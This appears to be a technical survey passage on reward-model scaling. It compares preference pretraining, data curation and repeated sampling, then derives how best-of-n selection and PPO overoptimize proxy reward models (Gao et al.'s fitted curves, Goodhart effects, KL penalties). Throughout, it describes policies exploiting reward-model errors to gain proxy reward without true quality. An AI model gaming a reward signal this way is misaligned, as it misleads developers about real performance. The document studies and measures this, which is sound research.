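A reward model's loss can rise without its rankings getting worse. Suppose judges split 70 to 30 on every comparison and the model always prefers the majority's choice. If it gives that choice a probability of 70%, its average loss is 0.61. If further training raises the probability to 90%, the loss rises to 0.76, but the model still gets 70% of the comparisons right.

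Wang and colleagues looked for a different explanation, in style. They measured each response's length and its use of lists, headers and bold text. They then predicted the judges' choices from both the difference in reward $\Delta r$ and the differences in style $\Delta z$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma(\alpha\,\Delta r+\beta\cdot\Delta z).$$

Fitting $\beta$ to the judges' choices accounts for their style preferences separately, so the reward model is penalized less for ignoring them. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's judgments, where it remained slightly behind. The correction made a large difference on the Arena votes and GPT-4's judgments, but very little on the judgments of the trained annotators, who worked under strict quality control.

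The training curves show how the mismatch arises. Early in training, the reward models correctly judged 82% of held-out Stack Exchange comparisons in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which voters preferred the shorter one. The models were relying on length more than the voters did. With more data, they relied on it less, and their accuracy stayed roughly constant on the first group while rising on the second. Larger models also relied less on length, which puts them at a disadvantage on a test whose judges favor longer answers.

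Style explains why the larger model looked no better on opinions, but not why more training data failed to help. Overconfidence doesn't explain the failure of more data either, because the fitted $\alpha$ rescales the scores and should correct for it. Wang and colleagues leave the question open but suspect that Stack Exchange voters and the judges differ in other ways that are harder to measure.

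### Where preference pretraining saves labels

After preference pretraining, most developers would still fine-tune on comparisons from their own judges. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, 100,000 from UltraFeedback and 800,000 from a public mixture called RLHFlow. They did so both with and without preference pretraining, then tested each model on public benchmarks with a correction for style. The table gives the average change in accuracy from preference pretraining, in percentage points, excluding one set of chat comparisons on which every model scored about 97% or more.

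| Type of test | 7B model, 7,000 comparisons | 7B, 100,000 | 7B, 800,000 | 72B model, 7,000 comparisons | 72B, 100,000 | 72B, 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Planted flaws | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Opinions | +2.2 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +1.9 | +1.2 |
| Safety | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Preference pretraining most clearly reduces the number of labeled comparisons needed when answers can be checked. After preference pretraining, the 72-billion-parameter model averaged 74.9% with 7,000 comparisons. Without it, the same model averaged 72.2% with 100,000 comparisons and 78.1% with 800,000. The 7-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, averaging 69.9% with preference pretraining and 7,000 comparisons, and 68.1% and 72.4% without it at the two larger label counts. On this measure,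 pretraining on 15 million forum votes more than made up for a fourteenfold cut in labels, but not for a hundredfold cut.

The datasets differ in labeling as well as size, because trained annotators rated the HelpSteer2 responses, while a language model rated the UltraFeedback ones. Part of the apparent reduction in the data needed may come from better labels, so these figures shouldn't be used to calculate how many examples from one dataset can replace an example from the other.

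Preference pretraining can also make up for a smaller model size when labels are scarce. With 7,000 comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter model with preference pretraining scored 69.9% on checkable answers, about the same as the 72-billion-parameter model without it, which scored 69.7%. With 800,000 comparisons, the larger model led 78.1% to 74.0%.

The benefit did not always grow with model size. On checkable answers, the larger model gained more when fine-tuned on 7,000 or 100,000 comparisons, but less with 800,000. On planted flaws, the smaller model gained more with every dataset. The 72-billion-parameter model scored about 90% on two of those three tests before fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning disrupted some of the simple features it had learned. A developer with a large model and many labels should check that fine-tuning hasn't undone what the model learned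 from the votes.

### Comparisons without any judges

Raw text can provide comparisons without human labels because it shows which passage follows which. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) split mathematical web pages into 512-token openings and 1,024-token continuations, then trained the reward model to score each opening's true continuation above the continuations of other openings in the same batch. In a batch of 32, each true continuation is compared with 31 wrong ones. The full training set of 11 million tokens therefore yields over 200,000 comparisons from about 7,000 opening-continuation pairs.

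The wrong continuations have to be plausible for this pretraining to help much. When Fan and colleagues allowed cuts in the middle of a sentence, many continuations in a batch came from the same document, and the best score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, rose by 7.7 points. When they cut only at sentence boundaries, the batches mixed unrelated passages and the gain was 0.8 points.

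They trained four models, which is too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of the base model:

| Base model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 60.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 3 billion | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7 billion | 73.8 | 57.0 |

Within each family, the larger model scored higher. But at 3 billion parameters, the Qwen model scored 10 points higher than the Llama model on RewardBench 2, about as much as Qwen gained between 3 and 7 billion. The Qwen models had already been trained to follow instructions, so they started with some information about what makes a good answer.

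The 7.7-point gain is also less impressive because it is the peak during training, measured on the benchmark itself, and is relative to a scoring head with random weights, which scores about 26%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained a reward model on curated comparisons, starting from the instruction-tuned version of the same 3-billion-parameter Llama, and it scored 74.7%, more than twice the web-text model's 36.2%. In this range, the source of the comparisons mattered far more than tripling the number of parameters.

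Web text looks more useful as preparation for later training on preference labels. Fan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama on a mixture of ordinary preference datasets from three starting points. The plain base model gained 6.5 points on RewardBench 2, the web-text reward model gained 10.4, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama gained 13.1. Developers who already have an instruction-tuned model may therefore gain little from training on web text first, although Fan and colleagues did not test the two together.

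### Better data in place of more parameters

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters beat one with 70 billion on five of seven benchmarks. The small model averaged 75.2%, and the large one, previously the best open reward model, averaged 73.8%. The small model was built on Qwen3 and the large one on Llama 3.1, an older family, so the two differ in base model generation as well as training data.

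Another result from the same team largely avoids that problem. Their reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8%, 12 points more than the 70-billion-parameter model from the same generation. An earlier Skywork reward model with the same base averaged 69.1%. Since the base model didn't change, most of that 16.7-point difference probably comes from the training data, though the training settings may also have changed.

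Size still helped when the data stayed the same. All the models in this table were trained on the same 26 million comparisons:

| Base model family | About 1 billion parameters or less | 1.7 to 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 70.9 (0.6 billion) | 75.2 (1.7 billion), 77.8 (4 billion) | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 72.3 (1 billion) | 77.1 (3 billion) | 85.8 |

The team did not train a larger model on this data because of the cost, so these results don't show how much a 70-billion-parameter model would gain from it. They add to the evidence that parameter count is a poor guide across model families. The two 8-billion-parameter models differ by 6.5 points, with the one from the older family ahead, and that difference is larger than Qwen3's gain from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

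Model size mattered most when the worse response was more elaborately written. On one benchmark's comparisons of this kind, the Qwen3 models' accuracy rose from 54.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% at 8 billion. When style favored the better response, all four scored between 90% and 93%. This fits the finding of Wang and colleagues that larger models rely less on style. Data also mattered, since the older 70-billion-parameter model scored only 54.0% on the misleading comparisons.

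The 1.7-billion-parameter model also looks weaker when tested against human judgments. On a private set of these, it agreed with people 71.0% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, even though it had beaten GPT-4o by almost 5 points on the public benchmarks.

The data that made these small models competitive took a good deal of human work. Annotators checked an initial set of comparisons under a detailed protocol, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labeled similar comparisons, using the human-checked ones as examples. The team trained a reward model on the result, found where it disagreed with the annotators, and collected more comparisons of that kind. After eight rounds, the team used the trained reward models to filter and correct millions more comparisons without further human help. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons,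 a few percent of the total at most.

That small share accounted for most of the improvement. When the team repeated the eight rounds with automatic filtering but no human guidance, the average score reached about 74%, compared with 83% for the full procedure. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve on the initial model. Curation can thus substitute for model size, but partly by using more expert time, which a larger base model was supposed to save.

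### More computation in place of more parameters

A reward model can also use more computation on each score. This is difficult with a scalar head, because running the model twice on the same response gives the same number. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write out its judgment. The model generates principles suited to the prompt, critiques the responses against them, and rates each response from 1 to 10. Each run produces different principles and ratings, so adding up the ratings from several runs gives a finer and often more accurate score. A second reward model estimates which critiques are sound and guides how the ratings are combined.

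Liu and colleagues' model, DeepSeek-GRM, starts from Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. They report that sampling it repeatedly could improve results more than applying the same training to larger models, up to 671 billion parameters. This comparison also changes the model family, because Gemma 2 has no version that large. Repeated sampling doesn't necessarily take less computation, either. Generating 32 judgments with 27 billion parameters takes about as much computation as generating one judgment of the same length with 864 billion, if the larger model uses all its parameters for every token. The smaller model does need much less memory.

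Written judgments helped on some tests but not others. With guided voting, DeepSeek-GRM scored 90.4% on RewardBench, compared with 81.7% for a 27-billion-parameter reward model with a scalar head, which Liu and colleagues trained as a baseline. On a benchmark of checkable answers, the scalar model scored higher, 66.7% to 63.2%.

J1, another reward model that reasons before it scores, is a closer test because it comes in Llama versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. According to scores collected in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the small version got 59.2% on the same benchmark of checkable answers, and a majority vote over 32 samples raised this to 61.9%. The large version got 72.9% without voting, so voting closed only about a fifth of the gap.

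Longer reasoning can help more than voting, but the benefit depends on the question. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also lists results for o3-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model with adjustable effort, as a judge of difficult comparisons. Raising its effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning problems, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge questions. The paper's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model scored 76.6% on the knowledge questions without generating any reasoning. Extra reasoning can help a judge work through a proof or a program step by step, but it helps less when the judge lacks the relevant facts.

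## Best-of-n selection against reward models of different sizes

Selecting the best of n responses with a reward model improves quality at first, but can reduce it as n grows. Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall for reward models of different sizes and fitted both with one short formula. In their experiments, heavy selection reduced quality less when the reward model was larger.

### Measuring selection against a gold reward model

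Human labels would have cost too much for this experiment. Fitting a curve requires many estimates of how often people prefer one response to another, and each estimate takes many labels because the differences are often small. Gao and colleagues therefore used their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to train language models to follow instructions. The model labeled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, and the researchers held out 10,000 of them to test the proxies.

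Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as well as two smaller ones that they excluded because their accuracy was close to chance. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters throughout, so only the reward model's size changed. All the models came from OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 family of language models.

To make the scores comparable, the researchers shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. They also scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means that the selected responses score half a standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

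They did not need a new batch of responses for every value of n. Using a method from *WebGPT*, they drew one large pool of N responses per prompt and calculated the average result over every possible subset of n. If we sort the pool from the lowest proxy score to the highest, the response in position $i$ wins a random subset with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\bigg/\binom{N}{n},$$

because it wins when the other $n-1$ members of the subset all come from the $i-1$ responses below it. In a pool of four with n = 2, the top response wins half the time, the second a third of the time and the third a sixth of the time.

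One prompt from the experiment was a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The table shows the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected from larger and larger batches:

| Responses sampled | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels or clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that won't stay full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
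| 30 | Something used for stirring | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never goes down, because enlarging the batch cannot lower the maximum. The gold score peaks at the right answer, falls, and then recovers. Gold scores on single prompts are often this erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts. The gold reward model scores the pothole above the sponge, so its scores on riddles are imperfect too.

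### How far selection moves the policy

The formula for gold reward uses *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, this divergence depends only on n.

Rank the initial policy's possible responses by proxy score, and let $u$ be the share of them that score below a given response. For that response to win, the other $n-1$ samples must all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the n samples could be the winner, so selection makes the response $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. With n = 2, the very best response becomes twice as likely, and the median response stays exactly as likely as it was. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses:

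$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the highest of n random draws between 0 and 1.

This derivation assumes that no two samples tie. When the policy often repeats itself, the true divergence is smaller, so *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats the formula as an upper bound. For example, if a policy has only two possible responses, each with a probability of 50%, best-of-1,000 almost always returns the one with the higher score. This doubles that response's probability, so the divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.7 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. The riddle has a milder version of this problem, because the proxy selected the same tornado answer at n = 100, 300 and 1,000. Long responses rarely repeat exactly, so the formula should be close for them.

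### The fitted curve and its peak

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward closely follows

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)=\alpha d-\beta d^2,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. (Reinforcement learning needs a different formula.) When *d* is small, the first term dominates and gold reward rises by about $\alpha$ for each unit of *d*. The second term grows with the square of *d*, so it eventually overtakes the first.

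The peak is where the slope is zero:

$$R'(d)=\alpha-2\beta d=0,\qquad d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}.$$

Putting this distance back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

$$R(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{2\beta}-\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

At twice the distance, $\alpha/\beta$, all the gains are gone and the selected responses are no better than the initial policy's average.

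The caption to the paper's chart of maximum gold scores gives a different expression, $\alpha/(2\beta)$, which is the distance at which the peak occurs. Since $\alpha$ is reward per unit of distance and $\beta$ is reward per unit of distance squared, their ratio is a distance. The predicted maximum score is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The 2023 conference version has the same caption expression. It is probably a mistake, though the caption alone isn't enough to tell which expression Gao and colleagues plotted.

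### What changes with size

Both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's parameter count. Gao and colleagues describe $\beta$ as decreasing with size. For a given $\alpha$, halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance to the peak and the peak's height. They also report that larger reward models gave better gold scores overall.

An example with invented coefficients shows how the two terms interact. Suppose a small reward model has $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$, and a large one has $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.1$. The small model's gold reward peaks at $d=1.5$, or about 25 samples, with a height of 0.45. The large model's gold reward peaks at $d=3.5$, or about 570,000 samples, with a height of 1.225. The caption's expression would give heights of 1.5 and 3.5, about three times too high.

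| Responses sampled | d | Gold reward, small model (invented) | Gold reward, large model (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | −0.10 | 1.21 |

With four samples, the large model's advantage is only 0.14. With 1,000 samples it is 0.83, partly because the small model has by then lost more than a third of its best gain. A larger reward model might therefore help a developer little when sampling only a few responses, but a great deal when sampling thousands. The large model's peak has limited practical importance, because almost nobody would generate 570,000 responses for one prompt. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only 0.10.

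Most of the difference between the two peaks comes from $\beta$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.7 alone would increase the height by 36%, while halving $\beta$ alone would double it.

### How far the formula can be trusted

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then tested up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and the curve they had fitted to the earlier range predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data, because they could not have chosen it to suit results they had not yet collected. However, the extrapolation was shorter than it may appear, because using 60 times as many samples increased *d* by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

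The formula must fail at some distance, because it predicts that the gold reward falls without limit, while best-of-n always returns a response that the policy could have generated. As n grows, the selected response approaches whichever possible response has the highest proxy score, and the gold reward levels off at that response's value.

The trend with size must also change eventually. If $\beta$ falls by a fixed amount each time the parameter count doubles, it reaches zero at some size, and beyond that the formula has no peak. The trend may also look too favorable near the top of the tested range. Gao and colleagues warn that their method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that it probably underestimates overoptimization more as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Their largest proxy was half the size of the gold model.

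The proxy scores were harder to predict. They rose almost linearly with *d*, but curved enough that a linear fit failed. Fitting the gold-reward formula to the proxy scores gave a much smaller $\beta$ and still underestimated the scores at larger distances. A developer who sees only the proxy score therefore gets little warning that the gold reward has peaked.

### Why noise slows the rise but doesn't cause the fall

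Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error. They connect $\alpha$ with regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy reward is the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. When both have normal distributions, the average gold reward among responses with a proxy reward of $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=c]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\left(c-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\right)\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

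The fraction at the end is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of gold reward from proxy reward, which equals the covariance of the two rewards divided by the variance of the proxy. An independent error adds nothing to the covariance, so the numerator is just $\operatorname{Var}(X)$, but it increases the variance in the denominator. Both variances are positive, so the slope is positive, and selecting for the proxy can't lower the gold reward. Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for errors with other distributions, as long as the errors stay within narrow limits.

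Suppose the gold reward and the error both have a variance of 1. The highest of 10 normal draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 averages 2.51, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. Without error, these would be the selected sample's average gold rewards. Because half of the proxy's lead is error, the averages are instead 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29. The error reduces the possible gain by nearly 30% at every batch size, but each larger batch still helps.

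Normal distributions also help explain why the fitted formula starts with a term proportional to *d*. For large *n*, the highest of *n* normal draws grows about as fast as $\sqrt{2\log n}$, and *d* grows about as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that if gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy at distance *d* can gain more than $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma d$ on average, even with perfect knowledge of the gold reward. In this idealized case, with $\sigma=1$, $\alpha$ can't exceed about 1.41, and noise in the proxy lowers it further.

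Gold reward can fall when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that they are occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward without being any more useful than the initial policy, even under a KL penalty. In best-of-n, the gold reward would rise at first and then fall back toward its starting level as n grows, because the response chosen from a very large batch would usually be the one with the largest positive error, and its gold reward would be about average.

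If the proxy's errors are independent of the gold reward, best-of-n selection can't make the average gold reward lower than it was before selection. A better response is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one with the same error, so the selected responses are at least average. If selection does lower the average, the proxy's errors must favor bad responses.

### Errors on rare responses

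Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches responses unlike those in the training comparisons. Under this interpretation, $\beta$ falls with size because larger reward models are more robust on such responses.

In best-of-n, the unfamiliar responses still come from the same policy as the training data, but they are rare. The 90,000 training comparisons contain 180,000 responses. A kind of response that the policy writes once in 60,000 attempts would appear only about three times among them, spread over different prompts. Yet best-of-60,000 sampling will often produce one, and will select it if the proxy scores it far too high.

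*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact effect of selection in a small example. The policy chooses from a handful of possible outputs, and the proxy overrates two bad ones that the policy rarely produces. As n grows, the average true reward first rises from about 0.31 to about 0.68, because selection mostly removes mediocre outputs. With n in the thousands, selection mostly picks the overrated outputs, and the average true reward approaches 0.10.

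Which responses the proxy misjudges matters as much as the size of the error. In a second version of the example, the proxy overrates an output that is already common. The largest overestimate is 0.9 in both versions, but in this one selection lowers the true reward from the start. If a larger reward model corrects errors on common responses, it should help at every n. Correcting errors on rare responses mainly helps when n is large, which is the pattern a lower $\beta$ would produce.

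This explanation is plausible, but the fitted curve can't confirm it because several kinds of error could bend the curve in much the same way. A smaller $\beta$ therefore doesn't show which errors the larger models avoided. One could test the explanation directly by collecting the responses selected at large n and measuring how much proxies of each size overrate them.

### Newer and larger reward models

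Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves in the *WebGPT* setting. Later groups have repeated parts of the experiment with newer base models. Their results confirm that best-of-n selection can overoptimize the reward model, but provide less evidence about the effect of reward-model size.

The closest match is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which uses proxy reward models of three sizes, all built on Qwen3, to select from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, it finds the n that gives the highest gold reward and measures how that peak reward grows with the number of training comparisons $M$. At all three sizes, the peak grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so each doubling of the data adds a little less than the last. The analysis does not test whether larger proxies reach a higher peak or reach it at a larger n.

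The theory behind that formula limits what size alone can achieve. It treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent, so the comparisons carry no information about responses that don't appear in them. If a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D_{\mathrm{KL}},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once the KL divergence exceeds the second term, only more comparisons can raise this limit. The size of the base model doesn't appear in the limit, which holds however the developer trains the proxy. But a real reward model can use what it learned in pretraining to score responses it has never seen. The theory represents this ability only crudely, through $p$, and the ability might be what gives a larger base model its advantage.

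Wang and colleagues' experiment on rent-seeking used proxies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters from three model families. They measured the share of the gain in proxy reward that had no matching gain in gold reward. At n = 64, more training data reduced this share from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. The proxies were too similar in size to reveal a size effect, and differences between the families would have obscured one. The Qwen3 proxy, with 1.7 billion parameters, needed 3,000 comparisons to match the accuracy that the two smaller proxies reached with 20,000. This is almost a sevenfold reduction in data, but its extra parameters would explain a reduction of only about 2.4 times, even at the higher exchange rate from the early summarization study.

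Reward models larger than any that Gao and colleagues tested can still fail early. *APLOT* (2025) trained proxies from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 40,000 comparisons, then used them to select responses to 300 prompts unlike those in the training data. A 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. When a 7-billion-parameter policy generated the responses, proxies trained with several standard methods selected responses whose gold reward leveled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 2 nats, which takes only about 19 samples. The paper's own training method avoided this over the tested range. Because all the proxies were the same size, the differences between them came from the training method. The unfamiliar prompts may also have made the task harder than the one Gao and colleagues set.

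The training method also mattered in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), which used proxies with about 2 billion parameters and up to 405 samples. Of the three methods compared, the proxy with ordinary Bradley–Terry training gave its selected responses the highest proxy scores, but those responses had the lowest gold scores.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied size within one family, but they tested repeated policy training instead of best-of-n. Among judges that answered without written reasoning, larger ones generally trained better policies. None of the newer best-of-n experiments described here isolates size and compares the peaks, so they neither confirm nor contradict the finding that larger reward models tolerate more selection, which Gao and colleagues established for GPT-3 models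 with up to 3 billion parameters. A developer choosing between an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter reward model would have to extrapolate well beyond that range or run a similar test with both.

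## Reinforcement learning against reward models of different sizes

Human evaluations have shown that reinforcement learning can overoptimize a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies with PPO, varying the KL penalty so that some stayed close to the initial policy and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

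One of these policies ended up about 250 nats from the initial policy. Best-of-n would need roughly $10^{109}$ samples per post to move that far, so reinforcement learning can reach responses that best-of-n never will in practice. The experiment used a single early version of the reward model, so we can't tell from it how the rise and fall depend on the reward model's size.

### The fitted curve for reinforcement learning

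To measure the effect of size, Gao and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against the proxies from their best-of-n experiment and scored it with the same gold reward model. They set no price on KL divergence. The average gold reward closely followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where *d* is again the square root of the KL divergence. The expression in brackets is the average gain per unit of distance. In the best-of-n formula, this average falls by the same amount with each extra unit of *d*. Here it falls by the same amount with each doubling of *d*, so the decline is more gradual.

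The peak is where the slope is zero:

$$R'(d)=\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0,\qquad d^*=\exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right).$$

At that distance, $\log d^*$ equals $\alpha/\beta-1$, so the height of the peak is

$$R(d^*)=d^*\left[\alpha-\beta\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right)\right]=\beta d^*.$$

The gain falls to zero at a distance of $\exp(\alpha/\beta)$, about 2.7 times the distance to the peak. At half the peak distance, the policy has 85% of the maximum gain. At twice the peak distance, it still has 61%, whereas under the best-of-n formula the gain there is zero. A developer who is unsure where the peak is therefore loses less by stopping at half the peak distance than by continuing to twice the peak distance.

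The formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, which is implausible. Bai and colleagues point out that a small policy change should change the reward in proportion to the size of the change, and the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Reward should then start out proportional to $d$, with a finite slope. Gao and colleagues tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which fixes the slope but extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried $d(\alpha-\beta d^{\gamma})$, but the best fits had a small $\gamma$, which makes the formula nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

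Gao and colleagues chose the logarithm after looking at all their curves. They checked that a fit to early training extrapolated to later training, but this is a weaker test than the one for the best-of-n formula, which they chose before collecting the later data.

### Why a small change in β moves the peak so far

For best-of-n, both coefficients changed with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ at every size, and $\beta$ then fell smoothly as the reward model grew.

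Since $\log 1=0$, $\alpha$ is the gold reward at $d=1$, or one nat. A constant $\alpha$ therefore means that the fitted curves for all sizes meet at one nat and spread apart beyond it. A larger reward model brings little benefit early in training and more later on. (Below one nat, the formula gives smaller reward models the advantage, which is another reason not to trust it near the start.)

Because $\beta$ sits inside an exponential, the peak is very sensitive to it. Lowering $\beta$ by 1% moves the peak outward by about $\alpha/\beta$ percent. The table uses invented coefficients, with $\alpha=0.6$ throughout:

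| β (invented) | Gold reward at 9 nats | Gold reward at 100 nats | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 1.01 | 0.47 | 20 nats | 1.08 |
| 0.20 | 1.14 | 1.39 | 55 nats | 1.48 |
| 0.16 | 1.27 | 2.32 | 245 nats | 2.50 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.24 to 0.20 moves the peak from 20 nats to 55, and lowering it to 0.16 moves the peak to 245. The best and worst reward models differ by only 0.26 at 9 nats but by 1.85 at 100 nats, because by then the policy trained against the worst one is far past its peak.

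The same sensitivity makes the peak hard to predict. Lowering $\beta$ by 5%, from 0.16 to 0.152, would move the peak from 245 nats to 363 but raise the gold reward at 245 nats by only 14%. The fit therefore gives a more reliable estimate of the reward at a given distance than of the peak's location.

### The KL penalty and the size of the policy

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n does for a similar change in reward. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step makes a small change to the policy produced by the previous step. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, *d*, grew about in proportion to the number of steps.

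Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Early on, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward. A trained policy's large KL divergence therefore doesn't show that it has overoptimized more than best-of-n would.

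Gao and colleagues trained policies with several different KL penalties, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty acted like early stopping. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance from its starting point, but the gold reward at any given distance stayed the same. The proxy reward at that distance rose, so the gap between the two rewards grew.

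Gao et al. warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from the initial policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty on that drift, and they did not know why.

Other groups have used very different KL penalties. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 per nat in their main runs, while Bai and colleagues used 0.001. The KL divergence in Bai and colleagues' runs typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

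Policy size made little difference to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, although the larger one might be expected to find the reward model's flaws sooner.

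Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies were small by current standards. A much more capable policy might exploit reward-model errors that neither of these could.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers can also interrupt training, collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so that *k* rounds of length $d/k$ take the policy a total distance *d*. The total gain is then

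$$k\,R\left(\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Retraining adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward compared with a single round. This gain grows with $\beta$, so retraining helps most with the small reward models that overoptimize soonest. In the invented example, the reward model with $\beta=0.24$ gives a gold reward of 0.47 at 100 nats. Splitting the same distance into two rounds raises this to 2.14, close to the 2.32 that the reward model with $\beta=0.16$ gives in one round. New comparisons and a larger base model can thus partly replace each other.

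The formula probably overestimates the gains from many rounds. In it, the best total distance and the best total gain are both *k* times their one-round values, so enough rounds would produce an arbitrarily high gold reward. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, because each round becomes so short that the original curve no longer holds.

The assumption of constant coefficients is also doubtful, because a better policy has less room to improve and its responses may be harder to judge. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies roughly every week. Their final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the initial models but only 67% accurate on those from the trained policies.

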